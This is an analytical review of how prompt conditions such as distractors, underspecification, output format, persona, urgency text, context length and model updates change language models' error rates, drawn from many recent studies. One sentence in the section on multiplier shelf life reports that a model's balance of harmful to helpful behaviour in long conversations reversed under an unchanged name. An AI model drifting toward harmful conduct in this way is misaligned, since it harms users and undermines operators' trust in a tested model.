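Distractor quantity is the number of other problems placed around the target, and distractor similarity is how closely they resemble it. Task interference gives the model a second task, such as remembering three words. Discontinuity shuffles the statements, either within each problem or across all of them. Underspecification replaces explicit information with something the model has to infer, such as "the latter" in place of a name. For each factor and task family, Gupta and colleagues ran 200 base problems on five open models: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma3-12B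 and Llama3.1-8B.

The effect of underspecification varied widely by task. Averaged over the models, it raised the error rate from 8.7% to 45.6% on contextual reasoning (36.9 points, a factor of 5.2) and from 11.1% to 19.0% on mathematics (7.9 points, a factor of 1.7). On analogies, the error rate rose by a factor of 1.2, and it could not have doubled because the models already failed 51.4% of the time. This ceiling does not explain the difference between contextual reasoning and mathematics, which had similar baselines. The difference also remains when measured in odds of failure, which rose by a factor of 8.8 on contextual reasoning and 1.9 on mathematics. A better explanation may be that underspecification meant a different change in each task. In mathematics, "the first person mentioned" replaced a person's name, while in contextual reasoning the model lost an explicit link in the chain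 it had to follow.

The following error multipliers are calculated from the accuracies Gupta and colleagues report for each model. The last column uses the error rate averaged over all five models.

| Change | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B | Llama3.1-8B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 problems instead of 1, mathematics | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 50 problems instead of 1, context | 8.0 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
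| Statements shuffled across problems, mathematics | 8.0 | 6.0 | 17.5 | 12.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Underspecification, context | 4.1 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Underspecification, mathematics | 2.1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Memory task added, mathematics | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In the first row, 50 problems in place of one cost Qwen3-4B 16.5 points and Qwen3-14B only 1.5. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The smaller model went from 7 failures in 200 to 40 and the larger one from 15 to 18, and the two multipliers lie about three standard errors apart on the log scale if the runs are treated as independent. The gap is just as wide in odds, at 6.9 against 1.2. (More problems also make the prompt longer, so this factor mixes distraction with length.)

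Qwen3-14B does not cope well with distractors on every task. On contextual reasoning, the same change multiplied its error rate by 8.5. On analogies, going from one problem to 20 raised its error rate from 2% to 50%, a multiplier of 25, while Qwen3-4B's rose from 45.5% to 69%, a multiplier of 1.5. In analogies, each extra problem shows the model another possible rule, whereas in mathematics it is mostly something to ignore.

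Models can also rank in opposite orders by points lost and by error multiplier. When contextual reasoning problems were underspecified, Qwen3-14B lost the fewest points of the five models (23.5) but had the highest multiplier (10.4), because its initial error rate was only 2.5%. An operator choosing a model would care about its final error rate of 26%, which was also the lowest. An analyst who applied its multiplier to a weaker model would predict far too many failures.

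The averages hide large differences between models. For underspecification on mathematics, the overall multiplier is 1.7, although four of the five models have multipliers above 2. Llama3.1-8B produces 70% of the baseline failures and so dominates the result, just as hard tasks dominate a mixed benchmark. The memory task in the last row lowered four models' scores by between 1 and 6 points and raised Llama3.1-8B's by 14.5, so the average shows almost no effect.

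Contextual reasoning shows a clearer sign reversal between models. With five problems instead of one, Llama3.1-8B's error rate fell from 20% to 6.5%, while Qwen3-4B's rose from 1.5% to 6%. If the runs count as independent, the two changes pass VanderWeele and Knol's test for a reversal. Effects also reverse between tasks. More similar distractors multiplied error rates by about 1.7 on both mathematics and analogies, but cut the rate from 6.2% to 2.2% on contextual reasoning, where the names in the question identify the right chain.

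Across all factors, tasks and models, the multipliers range from 0.2 to 25. One is undefined because Llama3.1-8B made no errors on contextual reasoning when the statements were in order. Its error rate rose to 19% when they were shuffled across problems. The extreme multipliers are rough because they are based on few failures (the baseline for the 25 is four in 200), but the spread is too wide for noise to explain most of it.

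Gupta and colleagues varied the factors one at a time, so these figures do not show how the effects combine. The researchers note that the effects may reinforce or offset one another in real prompts. The reference settings also differ, since the multiplier for 50 problems is relative to a single problem, while the one for shuffling on mathematics is relative to ten. Applying both average multipliers for mathematics to the 10.7% error rate gives 10.7% × 2.3 × 4.3, or about 106%, which is impossible. Combining them as odds ratios gives about 70%. No measurement is available to check either prediction. At least one interaction follows from the design, since shuffling statements across problems requires more than one problem.

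Presentation also harms larger models on more realistic tasks. Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two larger Qwen3 models questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. Adding irrelevant documents or passages lowered the average score by 26.9 points on contracts and 22.0 on papers. Those scores measure the overlap between the answer and a reference text, so they do not convert into error multipliers.

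### Changes between model versions

Models also change while keeping their name or family. An early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Ordinary randomness can look like drift unless it is measured. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the study also recorded how often one version gave a different answer when asked the same thing again, with figures of 2.8% and 7.0%.

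*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) comes closest to tracking a multiplier across model versions. The models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and any grade that differs from the human one is an error. Two prompts were kept fixed across versions. UMBRELA asks for the grade directly, while EXAM asks the model to rate how well the passage answers a set of questions and derives the grade from those ratings. The error rate under EXAM divided by the error rate under UMBRELA gives the multiplier for the change of prompt. On the 2019 test collection, this multiplier changed across versions as follows.

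| Model family | Versions | Error multiplier of EXAM relative to UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 2.5, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 0.96, 0.91, 0.97, 0.86, 0.89 |
| GPT Mini | 4o, 4.1, 5, 5.4 | 1.38, 1.16, 0.85, 0.86 |
| Qwen (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 0.82, 1.11, 1.24, 1.48, 0.68 |

The multiplier barely changed across five versions of Gemini Flash, but it reversed direction between versions of GPT Mini. UMBRELA outperformed EXAM by 17 points on GPT-4o Mini, while EXAM outperformed UMBRELA by 9 points on GPT-5 Mini. The reversal also appears on the 2020 collection. Three repeated runs of each Gemini Flash version had a standard deviation below 0.1 points, so random variation probably contributes little.

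An analyst who re-measures only the baseline after an update, as the stronger claim would allow, can mispredict the error rate under another condition. For example, GPT-5 Mini had an error rate of 64.4% with UMBRELA. Multiplying that by 1.38, the ratio of the EXAM error rate to the UMBRELA error rate for GPT-4o Mini, predicts 88.9% with EXAM, but the actual rate was 54.9%.

An update also changes which tasks fail. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, 28.0% of the UMBRELA judgments went from right to wrong, but overall accuracy fell by only 20 to 22 points because other judgments went from wrong to right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied such changes in six pairs of open models on six benchmarks. On one programming test, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of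 the problems its predecessor had solved. The old version's low confidence did not fully explain which ones failed. A multiplier averages over the tasks that fail at baseline, so it can change even if the update leaves the overall baseline error rate unchanged.

Prompts that leave out requirements seem especially sensitive to model updates. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements, such as warning a traveller about the weather, for three kinds of application. They wrote prompts that stated some requirements and left out others, then tested them on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After updates, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update, from May to August 2024, made the model 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim when the prompt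 left out that requirement. The effect of leaving out an instruction therefore depends on the model version, which is an interaction between prompt and model.

Other effects change little across model updates. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of broken Markdown boundaries in generated text, includes a rerun of unchanged prompts on seven newer models. When the prompt forced the model to wrap its output in a marked block, the failure rate was 95.5% in the original nine models and between 96% and 99.7% in six of the seven newer ones. However, the rate at which models added such a wrapper unasked fell from 36.9% to between 0 and 6.4% in newer models such as GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.6. Upgrading would therefore have reduced wrapper-related failures mainly in deployments that let the model decide whether to add one.

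A prompt can still work well after migration to another company's model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a production system from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. The original prompt worked surprisingly well on the new model, and neither automatic nor manual rewriting produced a clearly better one. The study compared prompts on the new model only, so it does not show whether the performance gap between good and bad prompts changed with the migration.

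### The shelf life of a multiplier

These results suggest that a multiplier should be reported with the exact model version and measurement date, and that it may no longer hold once the model changes. Providers largely control when that happens. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one audit three times over 13 months, in which language models decided whether to invest in startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of its four models, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under its old identifier, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of what it had been. Providers' notice periods ranged from zero to six months.

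That audit measured bias, not error. The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 combinations of model and audit round, but its size varied. If error effects behave similarly, a warning that distractors usually do harm could stay valid longer than any particular estimate of how much they multiply errors. The format and CogLoadBench results make even a general warning uncertain for conditions whose effects already differ in direction between models.

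Using the same model name only partly protects a study against changes in the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a measured bias halved under an unchanged identifier, while a related component stayed exactly the same. The model had used its reasoning mode in 59% of runs in June, but used it in 100% when the researchers later restored the setup. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a more drastic change. Two tests of ChatGPT-5 under the same name, two months apart, found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines avoids this problem, because the weights and surrounding software change only when they change them.

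Sometimes the old reference configuration cannot be rebuilt. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines how open-source applications coped when providers shut models down. Among confirmed migrations after a shutdown, human coders found breakage in 63% of those from Anthropic models, 29% from Google's and 19% from OpenAI's. Some replacement models rejected settings that the old one had accepted, such as a non-default temperature (the degree of randomness in the output). A baseline measured at that temperature has no exact counterpart on the new model. In 8% of genuine migrations the application failed silently, for example by turning the error message into an apology to the user. An operator who monitors only average quality could mistake such a failure for a weaker model.

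Developers also change the condition itself when they rewrite prompts for an updated model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how engineers at the company Tursio run a set of tests on each new model version, rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat until everything passes. The first migration took a couple of months, and the later procedure takes a couple of weeks. After a migration, both the model and the prompt differ from those used to measure any earlier multiplier, so the analyst has to measure again from a new baseline.

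## Factorial experiments on prompt format and other instructions

Factorial experiments test conditions in combination, so they can show whether the multipliers measured on one model predict its error rate when several conditions apply at once. Several factorial experiments on prompts involve code generation, where running the program against tests gives a clear pass or fail.

### Output format, persona and urgency

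Prompts in software tools often specify an output format, give the model a role and stress the task's importance. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, crossed three levels of each. The format was free-form code, a JSON object or XML tags. The prompt included no persona, a generic developer persona, or that of a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. It also included no urgency text, a moderate request for thoroughness and accuracy, or an extreme story about a production outage in which someone's job is at stake.

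This gives 27 prompts. Five OpenAI models each attempted 164 short Python problems from the HumanEval+ benchmark once per prompt, for 22,140 evaluations in total. HumanEval+ checks each solution with several hundred tests.

Eight of the 27 prompts contain all three kinds of instruction. For each, Jadhav and colleagues took the baseline pass rate (no format, persona or urgency text), added the change that each instruction made on its own, and compared the sum with the measured pass rate. A negative departure, where the measured rate is below the sum, is super-additive because the combined instructions produce more errors than expected from their separate effects.

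| Model | Baseline failure rate | Lowest and highest over 27 prompts | Mean departure (points) | Prompts more than 2 points short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 15.2%, 29.9% | −7.6 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 20.7% | 12.2%, 25.0% | −4.2 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.8% | 9.8%, 16.5% | +1.7 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.4% | 9.1%, 15.2% | +1.3 | 2 of 8 |
| o3-mini | 40.2% | 8.5%, 40.2% | not computed | not computed |

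The researchers left o3-mini, a reasoning model, out of this analysis because pass rates cannot exceed 100%. Its baseline pass rate was 59.8%, and each kind of instruction alone raised it by 20 to 30 points, so adding three such gains would predict a pass rate of about 120% or more.

Multiplying failure rates avoids that problem, because multipliers below one can't make a rate negative. With at least one instruction present, o3-mini, the excluded model, failed between about 8% and 23% of the problems. Each single instruction therefore had a multiplier of at most 0.57, and multiplying the effects of all three predicts a failure rate of at most 7.5%. No o3-mini prompt had a failure rate below 8.5%. The three instructions together therefore reduced o3-mini's failures less than separable multipliers predict, as they did for GPT-4o-mini.

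### The multiplier test for GPT-4o-mini

The largest departure, −12.2 points, came from GPT-4o-mini with JSON output, the expert persona and moderate urgency. Jadhav and colleagues report pass rates for the baseline, JSON alone and the combination. The counts for the persona alone and urgency alone follow from the paper's additive predictions, which are sums of the single effects.

| Prompt | Failures out of 164 | Failure rate | Error multiplier | Odds multiplier |
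|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43 | 26.2% | 1 | 1 |
| JSON only | 34 | 20.7% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Expert persona only | 47 | 28.7% | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Moderate urgency only | 29 | 17.7% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| All three, measured | 44 | 26.8% | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The product of the three error multipliers is 0.583, which predicts a failure rate of 0.583 × 26.2%, or 15.3%. The measured rate was 26.8%, about 1.75 times as high. Adding the effects predicts 14.6% and multiplying the odds predicts 15.2%, so neither is more accurate. All three methods predict 24 or 25 failures, but the model had 44.

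The choice of rule makes so little difference here because the effects are modest and partly cancel, since two of the three conditions helped.

The full prompt failed on only one more problem than the baseline did, although the paper describes the result as "super-additive degradation". Over all eight full prompts, GPT-4o-mini passed 78.4% of the problems on average, compared with 73.8% at baseline, a much smaller improvement than the separate gains implied. Its worst result among the 27 prompts was 49 failures, the same number as with the generic persona alone. An operator who relied on the multipliers would still have predicted little more than half the actual failure rate.

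### How much of the departure could be noise

Written out in pass rates, the departure is

departure = all three − format only − persona only − urgency only + 2 × baseline

Jadhav and colleagues call their measure a three-way interaction. In the usual statistical sense, a three-way interaction is what remains after accounting for the interactions between pairs. Their measure also includes all the pairwise interactions, so it can be large even if there is no three-way interaction in the usual sense.

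If the five pass rates were statistically independent, the departure of −12.2 points would have a standard error of about 9.5 points, and the baseline would account for half of the variance because it has a weight of two. The actual standard error is smaller because every prompt uses the same 164 problems, and a problem that is hard under one prompt tends to be hard under another. In the paper's paired tests, GPT-4o-mini passed 22 problems with extreme urgency alone that it failed with JSON, expert persona and moderate urgency, and the reverse was true for 6. Independent outcomes would have produced about twice as many disagreements. If the other prompts overlap similarly, the standard error is about 6.5 points. The departure, the largest of eight, is then a little under two standard errors from zero.

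The eight departures are not independent, because all of them use the same baseline result and each single-condition result appears in four of them. A baseline that was low by chance would make all eight negative, so averaging them removes little noise. The mean of −7.6 points has a standard error of roughly 5 points, and it would be close to zero if GPT-4o-mini had solved six more problems at baseline.

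The paper's most significant test for GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.004) doesn't establish an interaction between parts of the prompt. It compares only two prompts, so it can show only that they differ. The two were also chosen after the results were known, as the best single-condition prompt and the worst full prompt.

Prompt length is another possible explanation, because each instruction makes the prompt longer. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge this and note that real prompts with more constraints are longer too. Length is a weaker explanation for the departure from additivity than for the individual effects. The word counts of the three instructions add up, so if each extra word lowered accuracy by the same amount, the additive prediction would already include the effect of length. Length could produce a departure only if its effect grew faster or slower than the word count.

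### A clearer interaction between format and urgency

The same paper contains better evidence of interaction than its headline measure. It gives GPT-4o-mini's average pass rate over nine prompts at each level of each factor. The failure rates below come from subtracting the known results from these averages, which leaves the average for each kind of two-instruction prompt. "Format" averages JSON and XML, "urgency" averages moderate and extreme, and the second row averages the two personas.

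| | Neither | Format only | Urgency only | Both | Multiplying predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 26.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% | 21.0% | 13.1% |
| With a persona | 29.3% | 21.6% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 14.3% |

In each row, the combination fails about 10 points more often than the sum of the two effects predicts. Without a persona, that excess is about three standard errors, by the same rough estimate as above. The row with a persona uses entirely different prompts and shows the same excess, so an unlucky baseline cannot explain both. For the other two pairs of factors, the combined effect differs from the sum by only about one point, and the true three-way interaction is close to zero. The only substantial interaction in GPT-4o-mini's results is therefore between format and urgency.

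The two helpful conditions seem to substitute for each other. Either a format instruction or an urgent tone removes a good part of the failures, and using both removes no more than using one. Perhaps almost any extra instruction makes the model do the task more carefully. Alternatively, the grading software may be unable to extract the program from some answers to the baseline prompt. That would also fit the results for o3-mini, which did far better with any added instruction. Jadhav and colleagues built a separate extraction routine for each format and recorded which method recovered each program, but they do not report how many failures came from extraction. If many did, part of the interaction would come from the grading software.

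### Differences between model families

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the weakness depends on architecture rather than size, since both GPT-4o models show it and both GPT-4.1 models resist it. They suggest that GPT-4.1 resists it because OpenAI trained it to follow instructions more closely. The data also fit a simpler explanation, which is that helpful instructions had almost no room to improve the GPT-4.1 results. Those models already passed 87% to 90% of the problems at baseline, and the best result by any model under any prompt was 91.5%. When conditions have almost no effect individually, there is little effect for one to replace in another's absence.

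The ceiling probably affects GPT-4o as well. Adding its separate gains for XML and moderate urgency predicts a pass rate of 94.5%, higher than any of the five models reached. GPT-4o fell short of such predictions by an average of 7.3 points with XML but only 1.1 with JSON. GPT-4o-mini showed the reverse pattern, falling short by 4.6 points with XML and 10.7 with JSON. The paper attributes GPT-4o-mini's large JSON shortfalls to the difficulty of escaping characters and matching brackets inside a JSON string, but that difficulty should affect GPT-4o too. The pass rates themselves better support the paper's advice to prefer XML, since they were at least as high with XML as with JSON in every matching full prompt on both models.

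The GPT-4.1 models also look less stable when measured by failures instead of passes. Their pass rates vary by 6 or 7 points across the 27 prompts, about half as much as those of the GPT-4o models. But their worst prompt produces 1.7 times as many failures as their best, compared with about 2 times for the GPT-4o models, so prompt wording still matters to GPT-4.1 operators who count failures.

### Instructions that supply the same information

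An earlier experiment shows a more obvious cause of substitution. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) tested all 32 combinations of five optional additions to a prompt: two input-output examples, a request to think step by step, a persona, a list of available packages, and the function's signature (the line of code that names the function and its inputs). GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small each wrote 221 functions three times under every combination.

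The function signature helped most. Examples also helped, and their effect was significant for GPT-4o and Llama 3 but not for Mistral. Both specify the function's inputs and outputs, and their interaction brought no further gain in the regression. Adding step-by-step reasoning and examples to a prompt that already had the signature improved GPT-4o's pass rate by only 0.1 points.

Across all 32 prompts, GPT-4o's failure rate ranged from 42.5% with the signature and examples to 52.9% with step-by-step reasoning alone. The type of function mattered far more. All three models passed close to 90% of the functions that needed only Python's standard library, but between 31% and 41% of those that relied on other code in the same class.

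The package list and the step-by-step request gave the worst results when used alone, but adding either one to the signature gave slightly better results than the signature alone. Khojah and colleagues describe that improvement as marginal, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, researchers who tested each addition only on a bare prompt would have rejected two instructions that do no harm in the prompts developers write.

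The researchers' first package list stated that the function "uses the following packages", and the models then made errors with packages that the function did not need. The researchers reduced the problem by saying instead that the function has access to these packages but does not necessarily use them. A multiplier for "listing packages" would therefore depend on the exact sentence, which affects what counts as one condition.

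*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), an experiment on code for data analysis, crosses the persona behind a request's phrasing with the model's reasoning mode. None of its 252 primary comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, so it found no style of visible reasoning that was generally better. The interaction between persona and reasoning mode did remain significant after correction. The paper infers that phrasing does not change the difficulty of all tasks uniformly, as it would have to for a single multiplier to describe its effect.

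### Combining changes that do harm

Most of the instructions so far were neutral or helpful, but risk analysts care most about adverse conditions. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) tested 13 models on school mathematics problems with two kinds of harmful addition, separately and together. The "pathological" instructions were odd requests, such as to name a colour before every adjective. The relevant but unnecessary context was background on the people in the problem.

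On average, the odd instructions lowered accuracy by 8.52 points, the extra context by 7.01 and the combination by 12.91. Chatziveroglou and colleagues report that the combined loss was 66% larger than the average of the two separate losses, and present this as confirmation that combinations make matters worse. The combination was worse than either change alone, but its effect was sub-additive, since simply adding the two losses would give 15.53 points, or 100% above their average. Separable multipliers on the error rate would have overestimated the damage by even more, because multiplying always predicts more failures than adding when both conditions do harm.

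However, the combination was sub-additive for eight models, additive for one and super-additive for four. Command R+ lost 41 points when both changes were made together, although its separate losses added up to only 21. Mixtral 8x22B had a combined loss of 21 points, while its separate losses added up to 39.

Most of these differences are too noisy to interpret. Each experiment used a new set of 56 problems, so each problem counts for 1.8 points. The departure for a single model has a standard error of 8 points or more, and even the average shortfall of 2.6 points is only about one standard error from zero. The study therefore gives no evidence that these two changes reinforce each other, and it cannot establish that they weaken each other.

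Two features of the experiment could make the effects overlap. Each model wrote its own extra context, so the condition was not identical across models. The additions also sometimes led a model to write out its reasoning step by step without being asked. A change that distracts the model and also prompts it to reason both hurts and helps its performance, and a second such change may distract it further without helping it again.

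Combinations of surface changes to the text seem to be much more harmful. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answer. They introduced typos, dropped small words such as "the", split or merged words, padded the question with spaces, line breaks or quotation marks, added a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrased. In a check of 2,400 altered questions, with a language model as judge, 99.8% kept all the information needed for the answer.

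In a case study, Romanou and colleagues applied these changes in pairs to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and tested the open model Qwen3-8B on them. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45 points. Most pairs lowered it more than one change alone, and a second change rarely offset the first.

The worst pairs are super-additive if they lower scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. Averaged over six benchmarks, the two most harmful single changes to Qwen3-8B's questions were quotation marks, which lowered the score by 16.5 points, and typos, which lowered it by 8.5. Together they would lower it by 25 points if the losses added up and by about 31 if the error rates multiplied. A loss of 45 points is much larger than either. The comparison is rough, because the single effects may be larger on MMLU than on the average benchmark, and the case study covers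 only one eight-billion-parameter model.

The damage also depended on the order in which the researchers applied the two changes. A formula that multiplies one factor for typos by one for padding cannot represent this, because it gives the same result in either order. The order may matter partly because a program that splits words at random does something different to a text that already contains typos, so the final prompts differ. "Typos and split words" would then describe at least two different conditions, and an analyst would have to specify how real users' mistakes arise before measuring their joint effect.

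*Brittlebench* also reports that single changes to the prompt, rather than pairs of changes, altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This shows an interaction between prompt and model, like the reversals between layouts in the studies of format alone. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks disturbed the ranking most, while extra spaces around punctuation hardly affected it. On a mathematics test, for example, adding a persona or similar text raised Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 35% to 46% and lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B from 46% to 34%.

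### A pair of conditions with nearly separable multipliers

*Brittlebench* (Romanou et al.) tests whether step-by-step reasoning makes Claude Opus 4.5 more robust to typos, missing small words and stray spaces, and reports results averaged over six benchmarks.

| | Original question | Altered question | Points added | Error multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 8.00% | 10.79% | 2.79 | 1.35 |
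| With step-by-step reasoning | 6.98% | 9.36% | 2.38 | 1.34 |

The researchers report a statistically significant interaction (p = 0.005), because altered text raised the error rate by 2.79 percentage points without reasoning and 2.38 with it. They conclude that reasoning gives weak protection. The interaction disappears when the effects are expressed as multipliers, since altered text raised the error rate by about a third with or without reasoning. The odds ratios are also nearly equal, at 1.39 and 1.38. Multiplying the separate effects of reasoning and altered text predicts an error rate of 9.41% for the combination, close to the 9.36% observed.

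This is better evidence for separability than a null result from a small experiment, because it rests on almost 250,000 graded answers. But both effects are small, so different rules for combining them give similar predictions. Adding them predicts 9.77%, which is also close. The averages also cover benchmarks that responded differently. Reasoning brought little or no improvement on a mathematics benchmark and on one about common misconceptions, so the multipliers may not hold on each benchmark separately.

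### Answer order, labels and requests for reasons

People often ask language models to choose between options, which have to be listed in some order and under some labels. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, separated the effects of these features in a factorial experiment with 32 prompts. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as lists of countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied the order of the sets, the order of the labels, the type of label (letters or symbols), the wording ("closer" or "farther") and whether the model had to explain its choice.

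The researchers filled the sets at random, and every set appeared equally often in each position and under each label. An unbiased model would therefore pick the first option half the time. GPT-4 picked it in 63% of cases. This measures bias rather than error, because most of these questions have no correct answer. In a task with a correct answer, the same bias would produce errors when the correct option comes second.

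The features interacted strongly. GPT-4 chose the first option in 53.6% of cases when the labels were letters and in 73.4% when they were symbols. Symbols weakened its preference for particular labels, so a user who switched to them to remove label bias would have increased position bias. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model relies more on position when the labels are less informative. The question's wording also mattered, as GPT-4 chose the first option 70% of the time when asked which set was "closer" and 56% when asked which was "farther". When the labels were letters in alphabetical order and the question asked for the closer set, GPT-4 picked option B, which was also the first option, 91.7% of the time.

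Some of these interactions change direction between models. Asking GPT-4 to explain its choice reduced how often it chose the first option from 67.9% to 58.3%, but the same request made the bias worse in GPT-3. For Llama 3.1, the most biased prompt used symbols instead of letters, and the model picked the first option in 99.4% of cases. An analyst could not have applied a single multiplier, or even the full set of interactions, measured on one of these models to another.

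Telling the model that the order and labels were random did not help. GPT-4's preference for the first option stayed at about 64%, and Llama 3.1 began to favour the second option instead. Taking the majority answer over all 32 prompts worked much better. GPT-4 then chose one set over the other 50.0% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did so 50.1% of the time. Unbiased answers can still be wrong, so Brucks and Toubia also tested accuracy, using single words and an approximate measure of similarity. The results suggested that combining prompts made GPT-4 more accurate too. With this method an operator does not need to know how the features interact, but has to pay for 32 answers to each question. Where that costs too much, Brucks and Toubia recommend balancing at least the order and the labels.

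## Experiments that separate context length from distractors

Adding distractors to a prompt also makes it longer. An analyst who uses ordinary long prompts to estimate one error multiplier for length and another for distractors will therefore count some of the same harm twice. Suppose a model fails 5% of questions when the prompt contains only the relevant page, and 20% when it contains 50 pages, several of them close to the relevant one. One analyst could attribute this multiplier of 4 to length, and another could attribute it to distractors. Someone who applied both multipliers would predict an error rate of 80% (5% × 4 × 4) for the 50-page prompt, when the actual rate is 20%.

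The same problem affects CogLoadBench's comparison of one problem with 50, and agents, whose tool descriptions take up context.

### Controls for length and content

Researchers measure length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. To isolate the effect of length, they add filler that should not distract the model. They can use neutral filler, which is text unrelated to the question, such as random words or one sentence repeated many times. They can also use whitespace, which has almost no content, or mask the filler. Masking blocks all access to the filler but keeps the position numbers, so the question still sits, say, 30,000 tokens after the evidence. To isolate the effect of content, researchers keep the length fixed and change only the kind of text around the evidence.

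### Losses from length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a longer context hurts performance even when a model can find everything it needs. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The tasks were the MMLU exam, school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, short programming problems, and a task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds three of them.

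In a separate test, the models had to recite the evidence and question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 97% of MMLU questions, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays as filler. Its error rate on MMLU still rose from 36.8% to 61.0%. The table gives its error rates in both conditions and the resulting multipliers.

| Filler | MMLU | GSM8K | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 36.8% → 61.0% (1.7) | 12.2% → 24.5% (2.0) | 4% → 89% (22) |
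| Whitespace between evidence and question | 36.8% → 57.0% (1.5) | 12.5% → 19.5% (1.6) | 4% → 52% (13) |
| Whitespace before both | 37.1% → 56.5% (1.5) | 14.5% → 21.6% (1.5) | 3% → 23% (8) |
| Masked tokens | 37.2% → 58.3% (1.6) | 13.9% → 33.5% (2.4) | 3% → 53% (18) |

On MMLU, whitespace and masking lowered performance almost as much as essays did, and the distance between the evidence and the question made little difference. Du and colleagues conclude that length itself lowers performance. On the addition task, distance mattered as well as length. The error rate with whitespace was 52% when the filler separated the evidence from the question and 23% when it came before both.

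Even for this one model, the effect of context length on error rate depends on the task. Adding whitespace multiplied the error rate by 1.5 on MMLU and by 13 on addition. The gap is just as wide in odds of failure, which rose by factors of 2.3 and 26. The addition task may be so sensitive because it contains its own distractors: the model needs only three of the 50 variables.

Stronger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o made no mistakes on the addition task, and its error rate on MMLU rose from 17.6% to 18.6%. On GSM8K, its error rate rose from 12.2% to 19.2%, while Gemini 2.0's fell from 16.8% to 10.6%. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the apparent reversal in the two models' ranking on GSM8K needs confirming.

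They also tested a remedy, in which the model first recites the relevant text and then solves the problem from the recitation alone. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, this lowered the error rate from 29.4% to 23.8% without filler, and from 64.5% to 33.3% with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler. If the remedy had cut errors by the same proportion in both conditions, the last figure would have been 52.2%. The remedy helps more in long contexts because it gives the model a shorter context to work from, which removes much of the harm caused by length.

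### Losses from rival statements

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for retrieval. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contains one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for that code. In one version, neutral text surrounds the statement. In another, the same space holds more statements of the same form, each giving a code for a noun picked at random from a set of 51, so some give a second code for the river.

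With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed only 1% to 4% of the time. With competing statements, it failed 79% to 89% of the time at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other four models also rarely failed with neutral filler, though Liu tested them only up to about 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, failed 9% of the time with 2,048 tokens of it.

Most of the harm came from statements that gave the queried noun a rival code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models failed at most 3% of the time without a rival code and between 48% and 75% of the time with at least one. Liu also reports that a rival code multiplies the "loss", the fall in the log probability of the right code, by 9 to 110. These figures don't measure the increase in the error rate.

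The nouns in the filler are chosen at random, so the average number of rivals rises with length, from 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768. Anyone who measured only error rate against length in these prompts would have blamed length for errors that the rivals caused.

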